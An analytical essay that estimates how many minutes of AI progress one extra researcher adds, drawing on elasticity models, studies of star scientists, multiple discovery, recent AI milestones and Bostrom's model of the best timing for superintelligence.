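For some work, AI agents are already a cheap replacement for human researchers. Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, which is less than an average Anthropic employee costs in a week. People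 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a newcomer whose main skill is running experiments specified by someone else would compete directly with such agents.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged that the best model in April 2026 chose a better step than the researcher 64 percent of the time. But when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Good human judgement was still valuable, and each person who had it could direct far more work than before.

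Human review can also limit how much agents speed up a project. Suppose choosing and checking take 20 percent of a project's time, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then finishes about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could speed it up only fivefold. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem with code review. One more good reviewer may therefore be worth more than before, and one more programmer less.

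Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, some share of which agents can do, and extra work on one task cannot fully make up for neglect of another. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents can do half the tasks and supply as much labour as ten researchers for every human. With the substitution elasticity at 0.61, a new researcher who takes on the human half adds 3.5 times as much research as they would in a world without agents. Someone who can do only the automated half adds 0.08 times as much. Under the running assumptions, the first person adds about 31 minutes of progress a year and the second about 42 seconds, measured at the pace before agents.

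The advantage shrinks if agents learn to do 90 percent of the tasks without supplying more labour, because they have more tasks to cover and fewer tasks need people. A researcher who works on the remaining human tasks then adds about 6 minutes a year to a field that already does 11 times as much research as it would without AI. Tadepalli's model does not include any shortage of computing power for experiments. If agents fill the queue for chips with good experiments, even the person directing them may add little.

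### Minutes of progress

Adding one researcher to a field of 10,000 equally productive ones makes the field 0.01 percent larger and, at the assumed elasticity of 0.4, 0.004 percent faster. This gives the 21 minutes a year in the running calculation, or 10.5 after the discount for displacement.

The size of the field and the elasticity are both known only roughly. The following table shows how many minutes of progress one more researcher adds per year, after halving for displacement, if the field is a third of or three times the assumed size and the elasticity ranges from 0.15 to 0.6.

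| Researchers in the field | Elasticity 0.15 | Elasticity 0.4 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 13 | 35 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10.5 | 16 |
| 30,000 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 5 |

The assumed elasticity of 0.4 is probably on the high side. It is near the top of the range from the Forethought interviews, and well above the 0.15 that Davidson and Houlden's central figure implies for AI progress as a whole. The elasticity would be lower at a company where experiments wait a long time for chips, and higher for work that needs few chips or relieves a shortage of human judgement.

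The figures in the table are also rates at the time of hiring, and the gain may fade, because a field that gets slightly ahead also faces slightly harder problems and loses part of its lead. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months, which makes it 16 times better after a year. With β at 0.25, that improvement would halve the pace of progress if nobody added researchers or chips. The field has kept up its pace by adding both.

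Under these assumptions, the newcomer at first adds progress at a rate of 21 minutes a year, before the discount for displacement. That rate halves each year, so the total lead never exceeds about 30 minutes, however long the person stays. If the rest of the field also keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the lead peaks at about 10 minutes after 16 months and then shrinks towards zero, because the later, much larger workforce would have found the same improvements almost as soon.

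The fading depends on research labour coming from new recruits, whose numbers don't depend on how good AI already is. If AI systems do the research, better systems also supply more labour. In Davidson and Houlden's model of fully automated research, the extra labour from each doubling of software speeds up progress slightly more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations, but warns against reading that as a probability.

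Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this kind of acceleration would require research productivity to rise by 15 percent for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. They estimate that it has recently risen by about 9 percent per point, even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is accurate, though they think this rate is rising. If automated research becomes self-sustaining, a small lead could last. With a fixed supply of chips and no need for human researchers, a field that reached that stage 20 minutes early would stay 20 minutes ahead.

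## How much researchers differ in what they contribute

The running calculation's figure of 21 minutes of progress a year assumes a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers. Real researchers vary a lot, so an average can mislead. Suppose one member of a ten-person team finds ways to save 100 days of computing time a year, and the other nine save one day each. The average is 10.9 days, but nine people save less than a tenth of that and the other saves about nine times as much.

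The average is still the right estimate for someone who has no idea which of the ten they would be, because a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 days adds 10 days to the expected value. But most people considering a research job know something about their own ability. How far this should move their estimate from the average depends on how unequal researchers are.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, counted how many papers individual scientists had published and found a simple pattern:

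**authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n²**

For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and 1 has ten. In a field of 10,000 people that followed this pattern, with nobody writing more than 100 papers, about 6,100 people would write a single paper, and the average would be 3.2 papers. The roughly 580 people with at least ten papers, less than 6 percent of the field, would write about 45 percent of the papers. If papers measured progress exactly, and the average researcher added 21 minutes a year, most researchers would add less than 7 minutes.

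Real fields can be even more unequal. *Bibliometric analysis of publications on necroptosis from 2001 to 2021* covers 19,671 authors who wrote about this form of cell death. Of these, 74 percent had written only one paper on the subject, compared with the 61 percent that Lotka's formula predicts. The most prolific had written 45. Some of the people with one paper had probably published more in other fields, so the data exaggerate the differences between whole careers.

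Paper counts are also a poor measure of what people contribute. A minor result counts as much as a major one, and in necroptosis research, three of the ten most prolific authors were not among the ten most cited. Simple counts give every coauthor full credit, which favours the heads of large laboratories, and they leave out engineers who never publish.

Differences in output also do not prove equally large differences in ability. A researcher with one early success gets more money, assistants and computing power, which help to produce the next success. If someone else had received those resources, they might have produced much of the same work.

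### Coauthors and rivals of eminent scientists

One way to estimate what eminent scientists contribute is to see what changes when they die. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They chose people with exceptional citations, grants, patents or honours. These stars had an average of 47 coauthors each. For nearly all of the 5,267 coauthors, the economists found a similar scientist whose own star coauthor was still alive. They compared the two groups' publications before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

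After a star researcher died, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because coauthors were still using the star's last ideas. On average, coauthors had last published with the star about nine years before the death, so most were not losing a partner on a current project. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It fell no more when the star had connections to government funding panels, which suggests that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas.

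A newer study of such deaths, Si and Wang's *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (2026), also points to the role of ideas. Si and Wang used publications and citations to measure how similarly two collaborators thought. High-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who had thought similarly to the person who died.

A loss of 5 to 8 percent is small for one coauthor, but across 47 coauthors it equals the output of roughly two to four people. By the time of death, the average star had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as the average coauthor. A star's influence on coauthors may therefore have been worth more than the star's own papers.

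This influence does not seem to require working in the same building. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* used the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect scientists to study the colleagues who stayed. According to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka 小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the study, the government dismissed 13 to 18 percent of German university researchers in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed had better records than average, and some were Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their researchers, while others in the same university lost nobody.

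Waldinger found that losing even excellent colleagues from a department did not make the remaining physicists, chemists and mathematicians less productive. An earlier version of the study found that professors depended heavily on good coauthors, and that the quality of the local faculty mattered greatly to PhD students. Members of an AI research team share code and results every day, so they are probably more like coauthors than professors in the same department. Junior staff may benefit most from an exceptional colleague.

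A star can also discourage people outside the group. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at whole areas of research instead of individual coauthors. They took 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 and used a program that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. The counts left out the stars' own papers, so they measure how everyone else responded.

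After the death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by about 5 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little work in the subfield before. Non-collaborators published 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent, but did not publish more low-impact papers.

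Few of these stars had the formal power to keep newcomers out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main government funding panels, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to compete with someone so eminent. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 13 percent in subfields that lost one of the more heavily cited stars, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. Newcomers were also less likely to enter subfields where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels.

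A star researcher can therefore help close colleagues and hold back others. Collaborators get ideas they could not easily have found elsewhere. Outsiders see that the star's group is ahead and choose another problem, even if they have a different approach that might work better. Many of the outsiders who entered after a star's death came from other fields and presumably did less work in those fields afterward, so their arrival does not prove that the star had slowed science as a whole.

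Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A celebrated researcher might help a team choose better experiments while also persuading managers to give that team most of the chips. If the researcher's favourite approach is wrong, the company may not give a rival approach a fair test for years. But a frontier company differs a lot from an academic subfield, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that depend on large teams and expensive equipment. Outsiders cannot simply move into frontier training when a star leaves, because they also need the chips.

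### Estimates for AI companies

For AI research there are only informal estimates. The best known comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the studies behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where every researcher was as good as the company's best and one where every researcher was only as good as its median. The median of the eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Before seeing the replies, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four times as fast.

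The forecast also uses a figure of 2.5, which is easy to confuse with the survey result. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so raising everyone to the level of the best would speed up its research by less than 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway, in proportional terms, between an imaginary company with all-median staff and one with all-best staff. Each step, from all-median staff to the real mix and from the real mix to all-best staff, would then speed research up 2.5 times, since 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. They gave a range of 1.25 to 5 for the second step. Forethought first used 2.5 in a follow-up calculation that compared median researchers with the best, then corrected it to 6.25.

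Much of the difference seems to come from skill at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to this skill, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, including coding. AI researchers often call this skill "research taste". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* forecasting model, defines it as setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In that model, a researcher better than 99.9 percent of others has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The modellers say only some of their numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

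Neither 6.25 nor 2.5 says how many ordinary researchers one exceptional person is worth. Both describe how fast a whole company would go, and extra labour has diminishing returns. At the elasticity of 0.4 in the running calculation, multiplying labour by k multiplies the pace by k^0.4. A company would therefore need about ten times as many average researchers to go 2.5 times as fast:

**10^0.4 ≈ 2.5**

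By this conversion, one of the best researchers does the work of about 10 average ones. The figure rises to about 21 if the elasticity is 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's central value for software progress, and to 30 if the elasticity is about 0.27.

Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones, though they say so only in passing. They may be right, because the conversion counts better judgement as simply more labour. If a hundred average researchers would all choose the wrong experiment, hiring another hundred may not help. But the survey describes an imaginary company where everybody has excellent judgement, whereas one new employee can improve only the experiments they run or persuade others to run.

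These comparisons also cover only people who have already passed a demanding hiring process. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a frontier company ranks about 1,000th in the world. If so, a typical employee there could be well above the average of the 10,000 researchers in the running calculation.

### What very high pay shows

Pay is some evidence of how much companies think researchers differ. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Spread over four years, this would be $25 million a year, about 20 times the average cost of an Anthropic employee in 2026. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, so his figure is weak evidence of what anyone received.

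Pay differences were one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that some researchers are much better than others at choosing experiments. They also thought that the pay gap was smaller between the lowest-paid and median researchers than between the median and highest-paid, partly because hiring standards keep out most people who would be far below the median.

A company could have a good reason to pay one person so much. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on chips for experiments. A researcher who makes that spending half a percent more productive is worth $50 million a year to the company, and in this case high pay does reflect faster research. The same skill would be worth far less in a university department with a few hundred chips.

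But some of a researcher's value to a company may come from taking customers away from rivals. Suppose companies A and B both want to hire a researcher who would increase the profits of whichever company hired them by $20 million a year, entirely at the other's expense. By hiring the researcher, A would gain $20 million and avoid losing $20 million to B, so it could pay up to $40 million a year, and so could B. The researcher would do the same work at either company, so the bidding adds nothing to the field's progress. Customers may get a slightly better product, but the improvement could be worth much less than $40 million to them.

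Timing has a similar effect. If two companies are about to release similar models, a researcher who gets one out a month earlier may win large contracts for their employer. The field may gain a month's use of that model, or almost nothing if the other company releases an equally good one first.

Pay can also understate someone's contribution. When other companies copy a method, its inventor's employer usually earns nothing from the copies, even though they speed up the field. Researchers may also accept less money to work with better colleagues or more chips. An offer of 20 times the usual pay is therefore good evidence that a company badly wants someone, but it does not show that the person would produce 20 times as much progress.

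### From minutes to hours

If a researcher contributes as much as thirty average ones, including through their influence on colleagues, hiring them has the same effect as adding thirty average researchers to the field of 10,000. At 21 minutes each, that is about 10.5 hours of progress a year, before any discount for displacement. The survey-based figure of ten average researchers gives 3.5 hours.

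The usual discount of one half would reduce the 10.5 hours to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. That discount suits a newcomer who competes with people of similar ability, but it may be wrong for a star. If the star takes one ordinary post and pushes one average researcher out of the field, the loss is only 21 minutes, so replaceability hardly matters. If the company pays the star out of a fixed budget and goes without 20 average researchers, the field gains the equivalent of only ten average researchers, or 3.5 hours. The gain could also be small if the star leads a large project that another exceptional researcher would have led almost as well.

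Few people can know in advance that they will contribute as much as thirty average researchers. Studies of eminent scientists identify most of them by citations, grants and honours from a whole career, which someone choosing a first job does not have. Early promise makes such a large contribution more likely, but it remains unlikely even for people who show that promise.

As an invented example, suppose 1 percent of researchers are stars who each contribute thirty times the average, so that together they do 30 percent of all the work. Half of the stars have an outstanding record when they apply for their first job, and so do 5 percent of everyone else. In a field of 10,000, that makes 50 stars and 495 other people with outstanding records, so someone with such a record has only about a 9 percent chance of becoming a star. Their expected contribution is still 3.4 times the average, or about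 70 minutes of progress a year before displacement, but about four-fifths of it comes from that 9 percent chance.

A person who has led successful large training runs has much better evidence, especially if several companies that know the work want to hire them. Even then, a single success may owe a lot to the team, the chips or luck. Researchers can test their judgement more directly by writing down predictions about which experiments will work and comparing their record with their colleagues'. A long run of better predictions would be good evidence of research taste. Most newcomers have not yet seen enough large experiments to build such a record.

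## Would others have made the same discoveries anyway?

In the running calculation, a new researcher adds 10.5 minutes of progress a year after the discount for displacement. The last discount lowers this to about 5 minutes, on the assumption that others would soon have made half of the same discoveries. Studies of ordinary science suggest that this discount should be smaller, while the recent history of AI suggests that it should be larger.

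### Multiple discovery

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Cases like this, known as multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, are easy to find. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace).

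The sociologist Robert Merton suggested in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the same problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes his bolder 1961 hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton still thought talent mattered, because he believed one genius does the work of many lesser scientists and so speeds up science without being indispensable to it.

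If Merton was right, a researcher can change when a discovery happens but not whether it happens. A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot prove that, because it leaves out those that only one person made. The innovation researcher Michaël Bikard writes in *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge) that critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery.

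Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* avoids the first problem by starting from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looking for rival inventors of each. In 105 cases, more than half, someone else had at least described a version that could plausibly have worked, and in 72 someone else had succeeded or come close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter often had to guess whether inventors had worked independently, and a rival who came close might still have needed decades to finish.

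### Scientists beaten to publication

Ordinary research has far fewer duplicates. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the archive for pairs of teams that had uploaded the same structure before either result became public, so neither could have copied the other.

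They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's. But the loser's work was already finished and could almost fully replace the winner's. If the winning team had never existed, biologists would have waited a few more months for the structure.

Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27 percent, but the rate in the archive's data was 3 percent. An AI researcher's belief that other companies are about to find the same trick may be just as unreliable, although AI companies do pursue many of the same goals.

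Bikard instead found twin discoveries with a program that looks for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side, as if both deserved credit for one discovery. It produced 10,927 pairs, some of which journals had published back to back. The program misses duplicates that few people cite, so the number of pairs doesn't show how often discoveries are duplicated. Clancy reviewed these studies and several others in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimated a 2 to 3 percent chance that another team duplicates a typical paper at about the same time.

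### The discoveries that would have waited

Simultaneous discoveries are visible because both people finish. After one person publishes, others usually stop looking, so nobody learns when they would have succeeded. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether a finding would otherwise have taken another four years or another forty. Famous simultaneous discoveries are a biased sample because they are the cases in which the wait would have been short.

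Clancy makes a rough estimate of the missing waits. Let p be the chance that someone else makes the discovery in any given year:

**chance that nobody else has made it after t years = (1 − p)^t**

If p, the chance that someone else makes the discovery in a given year, is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody else has made it after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If p is 10 percent, that chance is 12 percent. These figures assume that p stays the same every year, which is doubtful, because later work can make a missed idea more obvious or lead everyone away from it.

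Important problems probably have a much higher p. Hill and Stein find in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors, who then rush their work. Clancy reports that the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that science has plenty of backup for its central discoveries but not for its more peripheral ones. The discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

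A few such waits became known when the Cold War ended. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

### The transformer and the bet on scale

A team of eight at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in 2017. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time, which made training slow. The transformer uses attention, a calculation that relates each word directly to the others in a passage, so chips can process the whole passage at once during training.

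Other people were close to the same discovery. Researchers had added attention to a translation system in 2014, and a month before Google's paper, a team at Facebook published a translation model that had also abandoned word-by-word training. It processed small windows of neighbouring words instead, and stacked many layers to connect distant ones. Since large companies were working on the same bottleneck, someone would probably have developed something about as good as the transformer within two or three years, though this is a guess, and the substitute might have looked quite different.

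OpenAI's decision to build very large language models is a better example of a step that others might have taken much later. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early paper on scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's errors fall as it grows and trains on more data, but few people believed in the idea enough to pay for the experiment. According to Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, nearly everyone else ignored such results until well after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had much less money and computing power than Google's AI groups, and Gwern credits its lead to the taste of a handful of people.

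Companies were already building bigger models. Microsoft had announced one with 17 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) a few months before GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Computing power was also getting cheaper, so each year more organisations could have afforded to train a model of GPT-3's size. Without OpenAI, a delay of one to three years seems plausible, and it might have been longer if the first attempts at other companies had disappointed their managers. Teams in several countries trained models of similar size in 2021, but they had already seen GPT-3 work, so their speed is weak evidence of when they would have tried it on their own.

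### Human feedback

People disagree about whether safety research on reinforcement learning from human feedback sped up capabilities. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, using about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

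Gwern thinks that training on human feedback made chatbots far more useful and enabled the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In this view, the method sped up the field mainly by bringing in money. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience, Google treated it as an emergency, and investors put billions of dollars into larger models.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended the work in 2023. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have been increasingly certain to adopt the method anyway as human feedback became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do and made the later catch-up more abrupt.

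The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without ChatGPT. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had trained on human ratings without reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that a useful chatbot did not depend on the method. But Google had not released LaMDA to the general public, and might have continued to hold it back. OpenAI's decision to give everyone free access to a chatbot may therefore have affected when the investment boom began more than the training method did. If the boom depended on both, each can look responsible for all of it, which makes the credit hard to divide.

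This evidence is too imprecise to support a single date, but a delay of about a year for a popular chatbot is easier to defend than a delay of five years.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The company described the results but kept most of the method secret. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model, and Google showed a reasoning model in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and published its weights (trained parameters) and a paper on how it worked. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar method on the same day.

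Rivals took four months to release their own reasoning models after seeing that the approach worked. Without o1 they might have taken longer, because they would have had less reason to choose reinforcement learning over other ideas. But DeepSeek was already working in the same direction. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it published the learning algorithm it later used for R1, and it had already used that algorithm to improve a model's mathematics. Even without o1, another company would probably have released a reasoning model less than a year later.

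### Two refutations in one week

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies independently solved the same famous problem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every possible method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists used this assumption to show that many other problems are hard.

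On October 26, OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks the limit, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, generating 14 million tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic's staff then worked with Claude on the presentation.

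Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic was not copying OpenAI. If OpenAI had done nothing, the world would still have had a refutation within days or weeks, depending on when Anthropic would otherwise have published. Being first in 2026 therefore saved very little time, even though the hypothesis had stood for 27 years. A human who refuted it in 2010 might have been 16 years ahead of anyone else.

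Bikard's explanation of twin ideas fits the two AI systems well: "People have the same ideas because they live in the same world." Models at rival companies learn from much the same scientific literature, and their developers use similar training methods. When a model does the central work, how long the discovery would be delayed without one company depends largely on how soon a competitor has an equally capable model and gives it the same problem. Competitors may take longer to try an obscure question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an obvious target, so this case has the same selection problem as the telephone.

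Reproducing the result took even less time. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by October 28, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The refutation has no direct practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

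### How companies catch up

Publication is the fastest way for a finding to spread. Google's "Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Companies have since become more secretive, but a product can still reveal a lot. Once OpenAI's o1 showed that long reasoning improved answers, competitors knew which experiments were worth the computing power. They can also train their own models on a rival model's answers, if they can get enough of them.

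Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Gwern describes how several of the people behind OpenAI's early success left, some of them to start Anthropic. They could not lawfully take OpenAI's code, but they knew which approaches had worked and, just as usefully, which had failed. A researcher who joins a careful company may therefore help a less careful one through colleagues who move there.

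Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread many improvements at once. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave developers a reasoning model close to o1 in performance and a description of how DeepSeek had trained it. However, open developers may have matched their closed rivals' scores using different methods. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open models are further behind the frontier than comparisons of public models suggest.

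### A 10 percent saving

Suppose a researcher finds a method that cuts the computing power needed for training by 10 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the field would normally take this long to gain as much:

**ln(1 / 0.9) / ln(3) ≈ 0.096 years, or about 35 days**

Cunningham and colleagues draw on estimates that training efficiency roughly triples each year. Their own figure, a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, is about 2.5-fold a year, which would make the method worth 41 days instead of 35. A given saving represents less time when the field moves faster, so the method would be worth only 14 days under Davidson and Houlden's assumption that AI software doubles every three months, which includes improvements beyond training efficiency. If computing power for training also triples each year, 35 days of algorithmic progress is only about 17 days of progress in AI as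 a whole.

Any one person rarely finds savings this large. About ten of them would triple efficiency, so a field of 10,000 people cannot average more than about ten a year. If everyone had an equal chance, a researcher would find one about every thousand years. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a 35-day gain is worth about 50 minutes, which is close to the average impact of 53 minutes in the first version of the calculation.

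Suppose rivals would have found the same method six months later. If the inventor publishes it at once, the field is 35 days ahead for those six months. Most of the lead then ends, because the field would have had the method by then anyway, but a little remains because researchers elsewhere didn't have to search for it. If five people at other companies would each have spent those six months searching, they can do 2.5 years of other work between them, which adds about 50 minutes of progress at 21 minutes a year. Companies may also have used the saved computing power for other experiments. If the inventor's employer keeps the method secret, the rivals continue their search and only that company gets the 35 days.

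For someone who cares about the next five years, a six-month lead covers a tenth of the period, so the running figure of 10.5 minutes falls to about 1 minute instead of 5. The share would be one half only if rivals took two and a half years to catch up, which is longer than the likely wait for reasoning models but possible for a bet as unpopular as OpenAI's on scale. An idea with only a 2.5 percent chance of rediscovery each year would keep about 94 percent of its value over five years, or nearly 10 minutes. One half is a reasonable average only for a researcher who spends some time on neglected ideas. A tenth or a fifth is more realistic for work on whatever every frontier company is already trying.

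### Changing the direction

So far, this section has covered discoveries that would turn out the same whoever made them, so a researcher affects only when they happen. But some technologies have several workable designs, and an early lead can decide which one everybody uses. Economists call this path dependence. When many people adopt a design, they build tools for it and learn its quirks, so a later design that would have been just as good at the start has to compete with years of accumulated investment.

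The transformer may owe some of its success to this process. It suited the chips of 2017 unusually well, and its popularity then gave chip designers and programmers a reason to make it even faster. If Facebook's design had become popular instead, researchers might have spent those years improving that one. Language models would probably have become powerful either way, but their strengths, costs and failures could have been different.

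Research can easily take different paths when scientists are isolated from one another, even if they started from the same knowledge. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year and largely ended joint conferences. In a study that Clancy describes, economists compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the papers' subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended.

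AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, changed both when the problem was solved and the direction of research. In a 2020 contest, its second version predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. The problem was famous and the training data in the Protein Data Bank were public, so others would probably have solved it eventually. In July 2021, on the day DeepMind published its method, a team at the University of Washington published a system that came fairly close to AlphaFold's accuracy. But that team had already seen DeepMind's outline of its approach and knew that such accuracy was possible.

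DeepMind's decision to share AlphaFold's predictions may have mattered more. In 2022, it and a European research institute offered free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 over half a century. A drug company with the same system would have had good reason to keep the predictions for itself. Because they were public, biologists anywhere could start with a predicted shape and spend their laboratory time on what the protein does or how to change it.

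A researcher is most likely to have this kind of effect before a field has settled on an approach, when several are workable and few others support the one they favour. Someone who makes the leading approach 10 percent cheaper usually changes only when advances arrive, and may strengthen the field's commitment to that approach.

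## Is faster AI progress good or bad?

The last factor in the calculation, the value of faster progress, applies to everyone alive and perhaps to everyone who might live later, so speeding progress up by even a few minutes can do a great deal of good or harm. Researchers who overestimate their own effect on the pace tenfold can still be right about whether that effect is good or bad. But if they believe faster progress is good when it is actually harmful, they do more damage the better they are at the job.

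### Lives lost to delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI brings such cures, the sooner it arrives, the more people it will save.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not safe either. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it.

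His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent**

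Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The real choice is usually about when to launch, since safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let p be the risk if the launch happens today and r the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy if:

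**p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁**

The right side is the extra deaths caused by waiting, and the left side is mostly the risk that safety work removes during the delay. The table below shows the delay that maximises life expectancy under these assumptions.

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
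| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

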